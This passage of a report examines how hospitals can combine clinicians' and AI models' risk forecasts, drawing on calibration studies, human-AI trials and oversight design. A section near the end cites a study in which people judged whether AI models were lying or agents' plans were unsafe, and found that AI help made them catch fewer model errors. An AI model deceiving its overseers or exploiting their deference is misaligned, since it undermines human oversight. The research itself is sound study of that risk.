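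A conventional risk model gives a probability, which a hospital can check against outcomes. Clinicians can also ask a language model how sure it is, and recent studies have tested whether its stated certainty reflects its accuracy. Most of these studies used medical exam questions.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 specialties. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

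| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The most accurate models were not always the best calibrated. The average error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a correction fitted in one specialty may not work in another.

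A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence can guide the weights. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help to identify which answers are wrong. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a 2026 study of children's wrist X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Neither its confidence nor that of two other models helped to identify fractures. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which also tested older models, found a correlation of at most 0.124 between their stated certainty and their accuracy.

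Confidence should also fall when information is missing. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Confidence Fails*, using 500 exam questions and five models. They first added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete. This was a weak test, because the questions still contained all the original details. The models' accuracy hardly changed, and only GPT-5 was reasonably well calibrated, with confidence slightly below its accuracy of 82–84%. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", and some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. That failure would be dangerous on a ward, where blood results are often missing.

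The probabilities a language model assigns internally to each possible answer may be a better guide than its stated confidence, if the hospital has access to them. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that these probabilities had lower Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested. For GPT-4o, the best model, the score was only slightly lower, at 0.09 against 0.10.

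Newer models have generally done better on these tests, and later ones have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the tests use exam questions with known answers, while a prognosis is uncertain even to someone with all the facts. None of these studies compared a model's stated certainty about a patient's risk of death with what later happened to the patient.

### A test for using certainty

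A hospital can find out directly whether certainty deserves a place in its combining rule. It asks clinicians for a probability and, as a separate question, how sure they are of it. It then fits two regressions to the same past patients. The first uses only the log-odds of the clinician's forecast (C) and the model's (M). The second adds the clinician's certainty, k, which is 1 for "sure" and 0 for "unsure":

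log-odds(p) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂M + b₃k + b₄kC + b₅kM

The important term is b₄kC, the interaction between forecast and certainty. The clinician's forecast has a weight of b₁ when she is unsure and b₁ + b₄ when she is sure. If b₁ is 0.4 and b₄ is 0.5, certainty raises her weight from 0.4 to 0.9. The last term lets the model's weight fall when she is sure. The term b₃k stops her extra weight from distorting the combined estimate when her forecast is ordinary. Without it, a sure clinician's forecast of 5% could pull the estimate well below 5%, even on a ward where 5% is the average.

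The hospital should then apply both regressions to later patients and compare their Brier scores, patient by patient. It should use certainty only if the second regression predicts better for these patients, even if b₄ was significant in the original ones. Yáñez and colleagues found that adding an interaction to their regression did not improve its predictions on BrainBench, although that interaction was mainly between the human's and the machine's answers.

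Whether stated certainty should set the weight may differ by clinician, outcome and site. In Philadelphia, certainty was informative for predictions of death within six months but not clearly for death in hospital, and it was more informative for physicians' predictions than for nurses'. But testing every clinician separately would take too much data. Even if a hospital pools all its clinicians, and they are sure about half of their patients, it needs about four times as many patients to measure the difference between the weights for sure and unsure predictions as precisely as a single overall weight.

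A mixed regression makes better use of the data by letting each clinician's b₄ vary around the hospital's average. A clinician with only 15 forecasts then gets a value close to the average, while one with 500 gets a value based mostly on her own record. Blanchard and colleagues used such a regression, with a separate baseline for each GP and each case. A hospital would also need to let the effect of certainty vary, because clinicians may differ in how well they know when they are right.

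Until a hospital has run this test, fixed weights are the safer choice. If stated certainty passes and the hospital starts using it to set weights, clinicians may learn that saying "sure" gives their forecasts more weight, and say it more often. The hospital should therefore keep checking whether forecasts marked "sure" are still more accurate than the others.

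## Why clinicians shown a prediction often do worse than the model

Every combining rule described so far needs separate forecasts from the clinician and the model. Most hospitals that use a model show its prediction to the clinician as advice instead, so the clinician in effect chooses the weights and can change them from one patient to the next.

People who see an AI's answer have on average done worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone. A doctor who sees a model's prediction could in principle beat any fixed rule for combining their prognoses, because the doctor may notice that the model has missed something about a particular patient.

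### The average across 106 experiments

The evidence for this is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The meta-analysis put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive g means that people with AI did better.

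| People with AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better member, where that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better member, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better member, in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better member, in tasks that create text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

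The first two rows show augmentation without synergy. In the next two, the result depends heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, combining them with the AI outperformed either alone. Where the AI did better, its help improved people's scores by 0.74 but left them 0.54 below the AI's, closing very roughly three fifths of the gap. Prognosis is much closer to the tasks with fixed answers than to writing or drawing.

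Neither showing people the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give these features less attention. That may go too far, because the experiments compared also differed in many other ways, which could hide a real benefit in some of them.

The average is a poor guide to any one hospital. About 98% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance (an I² of 97.7%). The participants included doctors, students and people paid for small online tasks, and few of the experiments concerned prognosis. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also makes the loss look slightly too large, because whichever side scored higher in a small experiment was probably a little lucky. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*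 that most of the systems were simple classifiers from before today's large language models.

The most important limit for combined prognoses is that nearly all the systems gave people a model's advice. The negative average is therefore no reason for a hospital to expect that averaging separate forecasts from a clinician and a model will fail.

### Knowing when to trust the model

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters so much whether the person or the AI is stronger because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to two experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which scored 73% alone. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which scored 73% alone.

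Some arithmetic supports them. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and people never abandoned an answer the AI agreed with, then only the cases where exactly one of the two was right matter. Those would be about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. In these cases, people ended up with the right answer for about 60% of the reviews, compared with the 69% they would have got by always following the AI. For the birds, they were right about 86% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

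People could have reached 60% on the reviews without any skill at telling good advice from bad, by accepting a random 78% of the AI's answers that differed from their own. But no random rule could have produced the 86% on the bird task, so the people classifying birds could tell when the AI was wrong.

Risk forecasts allow another explanation, because a doctor can move part of the way towards the model's number. Suppose a doctor moves 30% of the way for every patient. Suppose also that the weaker forecaster's errors are 50% larger than the stronger one's, and that the two sets of errors correlate at 0.3. The formula for combining two estimates gives the following error variances.

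| More accurate alone | Better member alone | Doctor moves 30% towards the model | Best fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Model | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.87 |

The same habit produces synergy when the doctor is better and a loss relative to the model when the model is better, even though the doctor judges advice equally well in both cases. In the second case, the doctor still does better with the model than alone, where the variance would be 2.25. But the ideal weight on the doctor's forecast is only 23%, and this doctor gives it 70%. So the pattern in the meta-analysis could arise simply because people give their own opinions too much weight. The second row also shows that pooling two forecasts by a rule might achieve synergy even when giving one forecaster the other's advice does not.

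### Wrong advice followed, right advice refused

Experiments in medicine have found people relying on AI both too much and too little. As an example of over-reliance, Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but their accuracy still fell.

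*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) describes a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4% when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw a systematically biased model's predictions. Explanations did not reduce the harm. On those figures, a hospital would do better to show clinicians no predictions if it thought there was more than about a 28% chance that its model was that biased.

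Under-reliance is less dramatic but may do more harm where the model is good. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), which Margondai and colleagues also describe, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own. Underweighting does the most damage when the AI is right and the radiologist disagrees. The assumption of independence is most harmful when they agree, because a radiologist who has seen a shadow becomes too sure on learning that the AI detected it too, although both judgments rest on the same shadow.

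Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure with a language model. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points higher than physicians without it, so over-reliance can't have been the main problem.

### Counting the two kinds of mistake

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show exactly how these mistakes determine whether a team achieves synergy. For each case they record whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer were right. Assume for now that clinicians never change an answer the AI agrees with. Two conditions are then necessary and sufficient for synergy:

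- When clinicians override the AI, they are right more often than wrong. Otherwise the team can't beat the AI.
- When clinicians give way to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong. Otherwise the team can't beat the clinicians.

The team's final answer differs from the AI's only when a clinician overrides it, so the team beats the AI if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. Likewise, the team beats the clinicians' first answers if the clinicians were right more often than wrong when they switched to the AI's answer. If the AI is more accurate than the clinicians alone, a hospital needs to check only the overrides, because a team that beats the AI also beats the clinicians.

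Clinicians sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with, so the general version of the theorem requires both margins to exceed the net number of cases lost through such changes.

The conditions follow from the definition of accuracy, so they can't be used to predict synergy until the outcomes are known, but they can then be used to identify the mistake that prevented it. Campagner and colleagues apply them to seven sets of diagnostic data in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer and answered again. The last two columns below are derived from their published counts. "Took right advice" is the share of cases where the clinician was wrong at first, the AI was right and the final answer was right. "Took wrong advice" is the share where the clinician was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong.

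| Task | Clinicians | AI | Clinicians with AI | Took right advice | Took wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk, bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation, small bowel videos | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
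| Bowel lesions, videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three tasks, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. This is the same pattern as in the meta-analysis. In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate and the first condition was not met. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes clinicians less willing to correct it.

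The counts suggest instead that clinicians did worse than the AI in those four tasks because they overrode it too often. They refused right advice 1,339 times and followed wrong advice 169 times. Clinicians who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI 86% of the time, so they were still willing to correct it. Answering before they saw the AI's advice may have encouraged them to override it, since a clinician who has already committed to an answer is probably slower to give it up.

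Clinicians also took correct advice far more often in the two studies with real AI systems (spine X-rays and bowel lesions) than in the five where the researchers simulated the AI. The seven tasks differ in many other ways, so we can't tell whether the simulation was the reason, but results from simulated advice may understate how often clinicians would take a real system's advice.

Answering twice can also improve accuracy without any advice. In the colitis study, clinicians' final answers were right 70 more times out of 4,336 than their first answers. Of that gain, 37 came from cases where the clinician's first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong, so switching to the AI's answer can't explain those 37. Some clinicians may have looked at the case again. Crediting the AI with such a gain requires a control group that answers twice without advice.

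### Weights that vary with the patient

A right-or-wrong count doesn't cover a doctor who moves part of the way towards the model. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, have a more general account. They divide patients into types and give the doctor and the algorithm an average error for each type, h and a. The doctor using the algorithm has an error between the two:

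combined error = w × h + (1 − w) × a

The weight w measures how much the result reflects the doctor's judgement, and it can differ between types of patient. In one example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 in two equally common types of patient. On average, the doctors are off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.50.

| Scenario | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Weight on the doctor, types 1 and 2 | Average combined error |
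|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor relies on the wrong one | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Doctor mostly relies on the right one | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same weights, more varied errors | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In all three scenarios, the doctor gives each forecast an average weight of 0.5. In the first, the doctor trusts the algorithm for the wrong patients, and the combined forecast is worse than either forecast alone. In the second, the doctor trusts it for the right patients, but the combination is still slightly worse than the algorithm's 0.50. The combination beats both only in the third scenario, where each forecaster is much better than the other for one type of patient.

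Donahue and colleagues express this as a condition. When the algorithm has the lower average error, the combination beats both members if

(H − A) × average w < covariance of w with (a − h)

where H and A are the average errors of the doctor and the algorithm. The left side is the cost of listening to a less accurate doctor. The right side measures how strongly the doctor's weight rises for patients whom the algorithm handles badly. In the second scenario the cost is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.100, so the doctor falls short by 0.025. In the third, the covariance is 0.175, which exceeds the cost by 0.050.

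A good doctor with fairly good judgement about advice can still do worse than a model, because the more accurate the model is overall, the better the doctor has to be at spotting its weak points. Under these assumptions, the doctor can't beat the model if it is better for every type of patient.

Donahue and colleagues also prove that a constant weight can never achieve synergy. Their proof concerns averaging errors, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from averaging a doctor's and a model's forecasts. If the doctor predicts grade 4, the model predicts grade 2 and the truth is grade 3, each is off by one grade but their average is exactly right. Donahue and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the combined error always lies between the two separate errors.

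For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the benefit of averaging appears only over many patients, but the average can still be more accurate than either forecaster.

In their model, synergy also means that at least one type of patient must get worse forecasts than the doctor would have made alone. In the third scenario, the error for type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type 2 were, say, patients who speak little English, the hospital would want to know that before relying on the better average.

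### Trials in prognosis

Few trials have shown clinicians a model's prognosis and measured how it changed their own. One of them, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), seems to show a large benefit. Fifty-one American oncologists each read three written cases of advanced lung cancer and estimated how many months each patient would live. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again. The form of prediction shown with each case was chosen at random.

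| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| Prognosis relative to their other patients ("poor", for example) | 56.8% |
| Life expectancy in months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The cases were invented, so these percentages measure how often estimates came close to a prognostic index, not to actual survival. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from a published index, which the researchers had adjusted with advice from specialists. The algorithm's prediction in months was a range centred on that same figure. For the first patient, the index gave 21 months, the algorithm gave 18 to 24, and any answer from 14 to 28 counted as accurate.

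An oncologist who copied the algorithm would therefore have scored 100%. The study measures how far oncologists move towards a prediction, and could not have detected synergy however they answered. It is also evidence of under-reliance, because between 12% and 18% of the answers stayed outside a range wider than the one they were shown, and oncologists named the algorithm as the main reason for their estimate in only 19.6% of cases.

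Seeing the prediction hardly changed the oncologists' decisions. They changed their recommendation about advance care planning in 1.3% of cases and about palliative care in 0.7%. They had some room to improve, since guidelines recommend both for all three patients, and the oncologists had at first recommended advance care planning in 82% of cases and palliative care in 70%. Parikh and colleagues conclude that explaining predictions might have more effect, but they did not test any explanations, and the evidence from diagnosis gives little reason to expect explanations to help much.

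A much larger trial, *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024), used real patients and outcomes. Eighty-nine anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists reviewed the records of 5,071 surgical patients and forecast death within 30 days and kidney injury within seven days. They also saw a model's predictions for a randomly chosen subset of the patients.

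| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for death | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| AUC for kidney injury | 0.688 | 0.734 |
| Agreement with the model about death | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with the model about kidney injury | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The difference for death could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76), while the one for kidney injury is suggestive (p = 0.06). With only 98 deaths, the trial could not rule out an effect on AUC between −0.070 and +0.097. It tested only for augmentation.

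*Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* attributes the result to clinicians anchoring to their own predictions. That can be only part of the explanation, because their agreement with the model rose clearly for both outcomes. The trial's design may also have contributed. According to the *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, the clinicians worked remotely, using the medical record, during the early part of each operation. They had not just examined the patient, so they may have had little information to add to the model's.

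When clinicians move towards the model's prediction without becoming more accurate, their prognoses also add less independent information if they are later combined with the model's.

Clinicians sometimes gain nothing from seeing a prediction because the model is no more accurate than they are. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists and trainees forecast whether patients' symptoms would go into remission. Their AUC was 0.58 both before and after they saw a model's forecast, and the model's was 0.59. The model tended to predict remission, and after seeing its forecasts the psychiatrists correctly identified more of the patients who went into remission (71%, up from 65%) but fewer of those who did not (38%, down from 44%). Combining the two forecasts by a fixed rule would also have helped little. Even if the clinicians' and model's errors were unrelated, the best possible weights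 would give an AUC of only about 0.62.

A 2025 trial had a positive result. Twelve cancer surgeons forecast death within three years for 166 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Their AUC was 0.091 higher with a model's help, though the confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.181. Like the anaesthetists' trial, this comparison is with unaided clinicians, not with the model alone.

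In a trial of 3,124 heart failure patients in routine care, alerts showed clinicians the predicted risk of dying within a year for about half of the patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1 year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure* reports that 38.9% of these patients were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 39.3% of the others. The typical clinician saw only five alerts in a year, which is very little practice at using them.

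In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) studied 1,830 alerts about hospital patients whose risk of death a model had put at 25% or more. The doctor who received each alert disagreed with it 15.7% of the time. The researchers narrowed down the flagged patients in two ways, keeping either those whose doctor agreed or those with a score of at least 50%. Both methods had an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for death within 30 days, so asking the doctor was no better than raising the threshold.

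This is a hard test for the doctors because every patient already had a high score, which removes the easiest comparisons, and a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what a doctor knows. The doctors had also seen the alert before they answered. Patients whose doctors agreed with it were much more likely to have a conversation about the goals of care or a referral to palliative care. Such conversations can change which treatments a patient receives, so they may have affected the deaths the researchers used to score the doctors.

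### Pooling answers given separately

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups mixing physicians with language models beat groups of either alone. Researchers simulated the groups from over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, made by physicians and five language models. Groups made up only of models beat 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but adding a person to them still helped. Adding even one model to a group of people helped too.

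The Institute's explanation is that people and models made different errors, and when the models were wrong, a person often knew the answer. A doctor who sees a model's advice can also benefit from this difference, but has to recognise which of the two is right. In the simulated groups, a rule combined the diagnoses, so nobody had to make that judgement. A person could not abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing a model's wrong one, or reject a model's correct one.

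Goh and colleagues also used written cases and a language model, but physicians who consulted GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone. In the other study, pooling physicians' answers with those of several models gave better results than the models alone. Consulting versus pooling was not the only difference between the studies. Goh and colleagues tested individual physicians, while the other study tested groups, and more individual mistakes cancel out in larger groups. Goh and colleagues also graded reasoning, whereas the other study checked the diagnosis.

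The Institute notes that mixed groups have an advantage particularly on open-ended questions with many possible answers, whereas most prognoses concern a yes-or-no outcome.

Results from prognosis also suggest that the arrangement is only part of the explanation. Fixed rules added nothing at City of Hope or Mount Sinai, where the models were much more accurate than the clinicians, although both rules were crude. In the meta-analysis, nearly all the systems used advice, yet the result changed from +0.46 to −0.54 depending on whether the human or the model performed better. The most reasonable reading is that the potential gain depends on the forecasters' accuracy and how much their errors overlap, while the arrangement determines how much of that gain they achieve.

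A direct test would use the same clinicians, patients and model throughout. It would compare each clinician's forecast after seeing the model's with a weighted combination of the clinician's earlier forecast and the model's, using weights fitted on other patients. The psychosis study has the clinicians' forecasts from before and after they saw the model's, as well as the model's own, but these forecasts are too inaccurate to reveal much. The seven diagnostic datasets also have all three sets of answers, but those answers are only "yes" or "no", which leaves little information to combine.

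### What a stronger model leaves for the clinician

Better models make it harder for the combination to beat both the doctor and the model, whether the doctor uses the model's prediction as advice or the two forecasts are pooled. With advice, the doctor has to be right more often when overriding a model that is seldom wrong. With pooling, the value of the doctor's forecast falls quickly as the gap in accuracy widens. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3 and the doctor's errors are 1.5 times as large as the model's, the best fixed weights reduce the error variance by 13% compared with the model alone. The reduction is 4% when the doctor's errors are twice as large and 0.1% when they are three times as large.

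AI systems already do much better than physicians on written diagnostic cases. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases. The 21 physicians averaged 20%, though they were generalists working without search engines or colleagues. GPT-4, an older model, scored 92% in the study by Goh and colleagues.

A stronger model may also make people less careful. In Dell'Acqua's (2022) experiment, recruiters given a higher-quality AI assessed job applications less carefully, and did worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Campagner and colleagues had this mechanism in mind when they described the dominance trap, though their own data mostly show the opposite mistake. Clinicians who at first refuse a model's good advice could come to accept its bad advice after years of seeing it proved right,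 and one-off experiments would not detect this change.

In most of these studies, however, the clinicians had no information that the model lacked. A doctor judging a written case knows only what is in the text, which a language model can also read. The anaesthetists in the surgical trial worked from the same kind of records as the model. A doctor at the bedside may know things that nobody has entered in the record, and even a stronger model would miss them. Studies based on written cases and records therefore probably understate what a clinician who has examined the patient could add to a strong model.

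## Designing oversight of combined forecasts

A hospital that combines its clinicians' forecasts with a model's has to decide who sees each number and when, who may change the result, and how to check whether the changes helped. The findings on pooling and advice suggest a procedure with six steps, though researchers have tested some steps much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record the clinician's forecast before showing the model's | Direct, but mostly from tasks other than prognosis |
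| Combine the two by a rule that has beaten both on other patients | Direct for accuracy, none for patients' outcomes |
| Send large disagreements to a reviewer | Inferred |
| Ask for a reason with every override | Inferred |
| Score overrides against outcomes | Inferred |
| Recheck the clinicians and the model over time | Direct evidence that both change, little on how best to monitor them |

For the woman on the surgical ward, the doctor enters 40% before the model's 10% appears. The hospital's rule combines them into, say, 31%. The doctor's forecast would justify an intensive care bed but the model's would not, so a senior doctor from another team goes to see her. The senior doctor might find that nobody has entered her latest blood pressure, in which case the nurse enters it and the model runs again. If the first doctor still thinks the combined figure is too low, they can replace it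 and give a reason. The hospital keeps every version of the forecast and later compares each with what happened.

### Why the clinician's forecast comes first

Useful evidence on the order comes from outside medicine. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the committee's.

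Some people worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through a list of subtasks that Gemini had usually already filled in.

| Help from AI | Committee's accuracy, all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 36.7% (Sonnet wrong), 36.2% (Gemini wrong) |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% |
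| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the committees corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes but agreed with it more often when it was right. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

The groups were not randomised, the workers were not experts, and neither kind of help closely resembles a risk score. Still, people who have seen the model's answer are less likely to correct it, and this matters for pooling because a doctor's forecast is useful to the hospital mainly where the model is wrong. If the hospital has already locked the doctor's forecast of 40%, it can still use it after the doctor has deferred to the model.

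Asking clinicians for their forecasts first takes time, and a ward may not be able to do it for every patient every day. It would help to know for which patients the clinician's forecast is worth collecting.

### Finding patients for whom clinicians add something

The earlier study of bleeding in the gut compared patients with identical model inputs. This works for a score with nine inputs but not for a model with hundreds, because hardly any two patients match. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical inputs with a looser condition. They call a group of patients indistinguishable if no model in a chosen class can do much to tell apart those who will have the outcome and those who won't. In symbols, for every model f in the class,

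|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

where X is the patient's data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose the class of models that the hospital could realistically use.
2. Divide past patients into groups that meet the condition.
3. Within each group, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the clinician's forecast alone.
4. For a new patient, find the group and apply its regression.

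If clinicians add nothing, the regression's slope is zero and every patient in the group gets the group's average risk. Alur and colleagues prove that when clinicians do add something, the regression's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α, where Ŷ is the clinician's forecast.

Suppose the models cannot distinguish among 100 patients, 20 of whom die. The doctor rates 25 of them high risk and 75 low risk, and 10 die in each group. The covariance is 0.10 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.05, so if α is negligible, the guaranteed gain is 0.01. The actual gain is slightly larger, at about 0.013. Giving every patient a 20% risk has a Brier score of 0.160, while giving 40% to the doctor's high-risk patients and 13% to the others has a score of 0.147.

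Alur and colleagues tested the idea on the detection of partly or fully collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays, using three radiologists and eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models predicted a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, so their predictions did not distinguish between these patients. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapse.

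| Forecaster | Patients without a collapse correctly cleared (of 42) | Collapses missed (of 106) | Correct answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists beat every model in this group on the study's measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient. That is an easy standard to meet, because anyone who gives every patient the same answer scores zero. Letting radiologist 1 decide these cases would have removed 18 false alarms but added 17 missed collapses. The radiologist's reading is more useful for adjusting the probability of collapse than for deciding the case. Of the patients in whom radiologist 1 saw a collapse, 79% had one, as did 49% of those in whom radiologist 1 saw none.

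The reference answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent skill may reflect habits that radiologists share. The task was also diagnosis from an image rather than prognosis. In prognosis, the clinician has more chances to know something the model doesn't, but the clinician's forecast can also affect the outcome, and Alur and colleagues say their method doesn't cover that case.

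In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model using 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of people. Within every group of photographs that the model rated alike, people's guesses still predicted the result. A clinician who is less accurate overall than the model may likewise be worth consulting about some or even all patients.

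A hospital with a single model can test clinicians' forecasts within bands of predicted risk, as the bleeding study did with its score. The bands have to be narrow. If one runs from 5% to 20%, the doctor may seem to add information simply by worrying more about patients the model has already put at 19%. To check whether a band is narrow enough, the hospital can test whether the model's own forecast still predicts outcomes within it.

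It could then ask for forecasts mainly in the bands where they help. It should still ask for a random sample of forecasts in the other bands so that it can detect whether the pattern has changed.

### Reviewing disagreements

A more ambitious use of the same idea, which Shi and colleagues also tested, is to let software decide for each patient whether to rely on the clinician or the model. Sonnet alone answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, and the unaided committee was right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either has it, would therefore have scored 78.0%.

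That figure overstates the opportunity, especially for yes-or-no outcomes. When the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, a coin flip is right half the time. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a perfect router choosing between Sonnet and a coin flip would have scored about 83%. Questions with more options would lower this number, but the point holds for predicting whether a patient will die. The gap between the better forecaster and a perfect router shows how often the two forecasters differ, and much of that difference can be noise.

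Shi and colleagues built routers that closed very little of the gap. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with models. Even when they chose the best policy for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources, though some combinations beat it.

The main difficulty was that confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The AUC for identifying correct answers was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement within the human committee. Recalibrating the scores brought the probabilities closer to the actual rate of correct answers, but didn't necessarily make errors easier to find. This is another reason to be cautious about weighting by confidence, although clinicians may judge their own certainty better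 than online workers do.

When a clinician and a model disagree, it is safer for a hospital to collect more evidence than to have a router choose between forecasts of 40% and 10% using only the information already available. A reviewer can examine the patient, ask the nurse what has changed, or find that a blood result belongs to another patient. No study seems to have tested such reviews of prognoses, so this advice is an inference.

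The hospital also has to define a "large" disagreement. Forecasts of 2% and 0.5% are almost as far apart in log-odds as 40% and 10%, but no ward would treat a patient differently at 2% than at 0.5%. A practical rule is to review patients when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a threshold for action. In Toronto, this rule would have led to a review of about 8% of patients.

The reviewer should look at the evidence before seeing either forecast. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of patients on whom the doctor and the model agree. Otherwise nobody will look into the mistakes that the doctor and the model share, and in Toronto more than half of the deteriorations happened to patients whom neither had flagged.

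### Overrides and their results

After the rule and any review, the doctor may still want to change the combined forecast. The form should ask why, with a short list of reasons:

- The doctor knows something about the patient that the record doesn't contain.
- Some of the data in the record are wrong or out of date.
- The patient belongs to a group for which the model works badly.
- The doctor simply disagrees.

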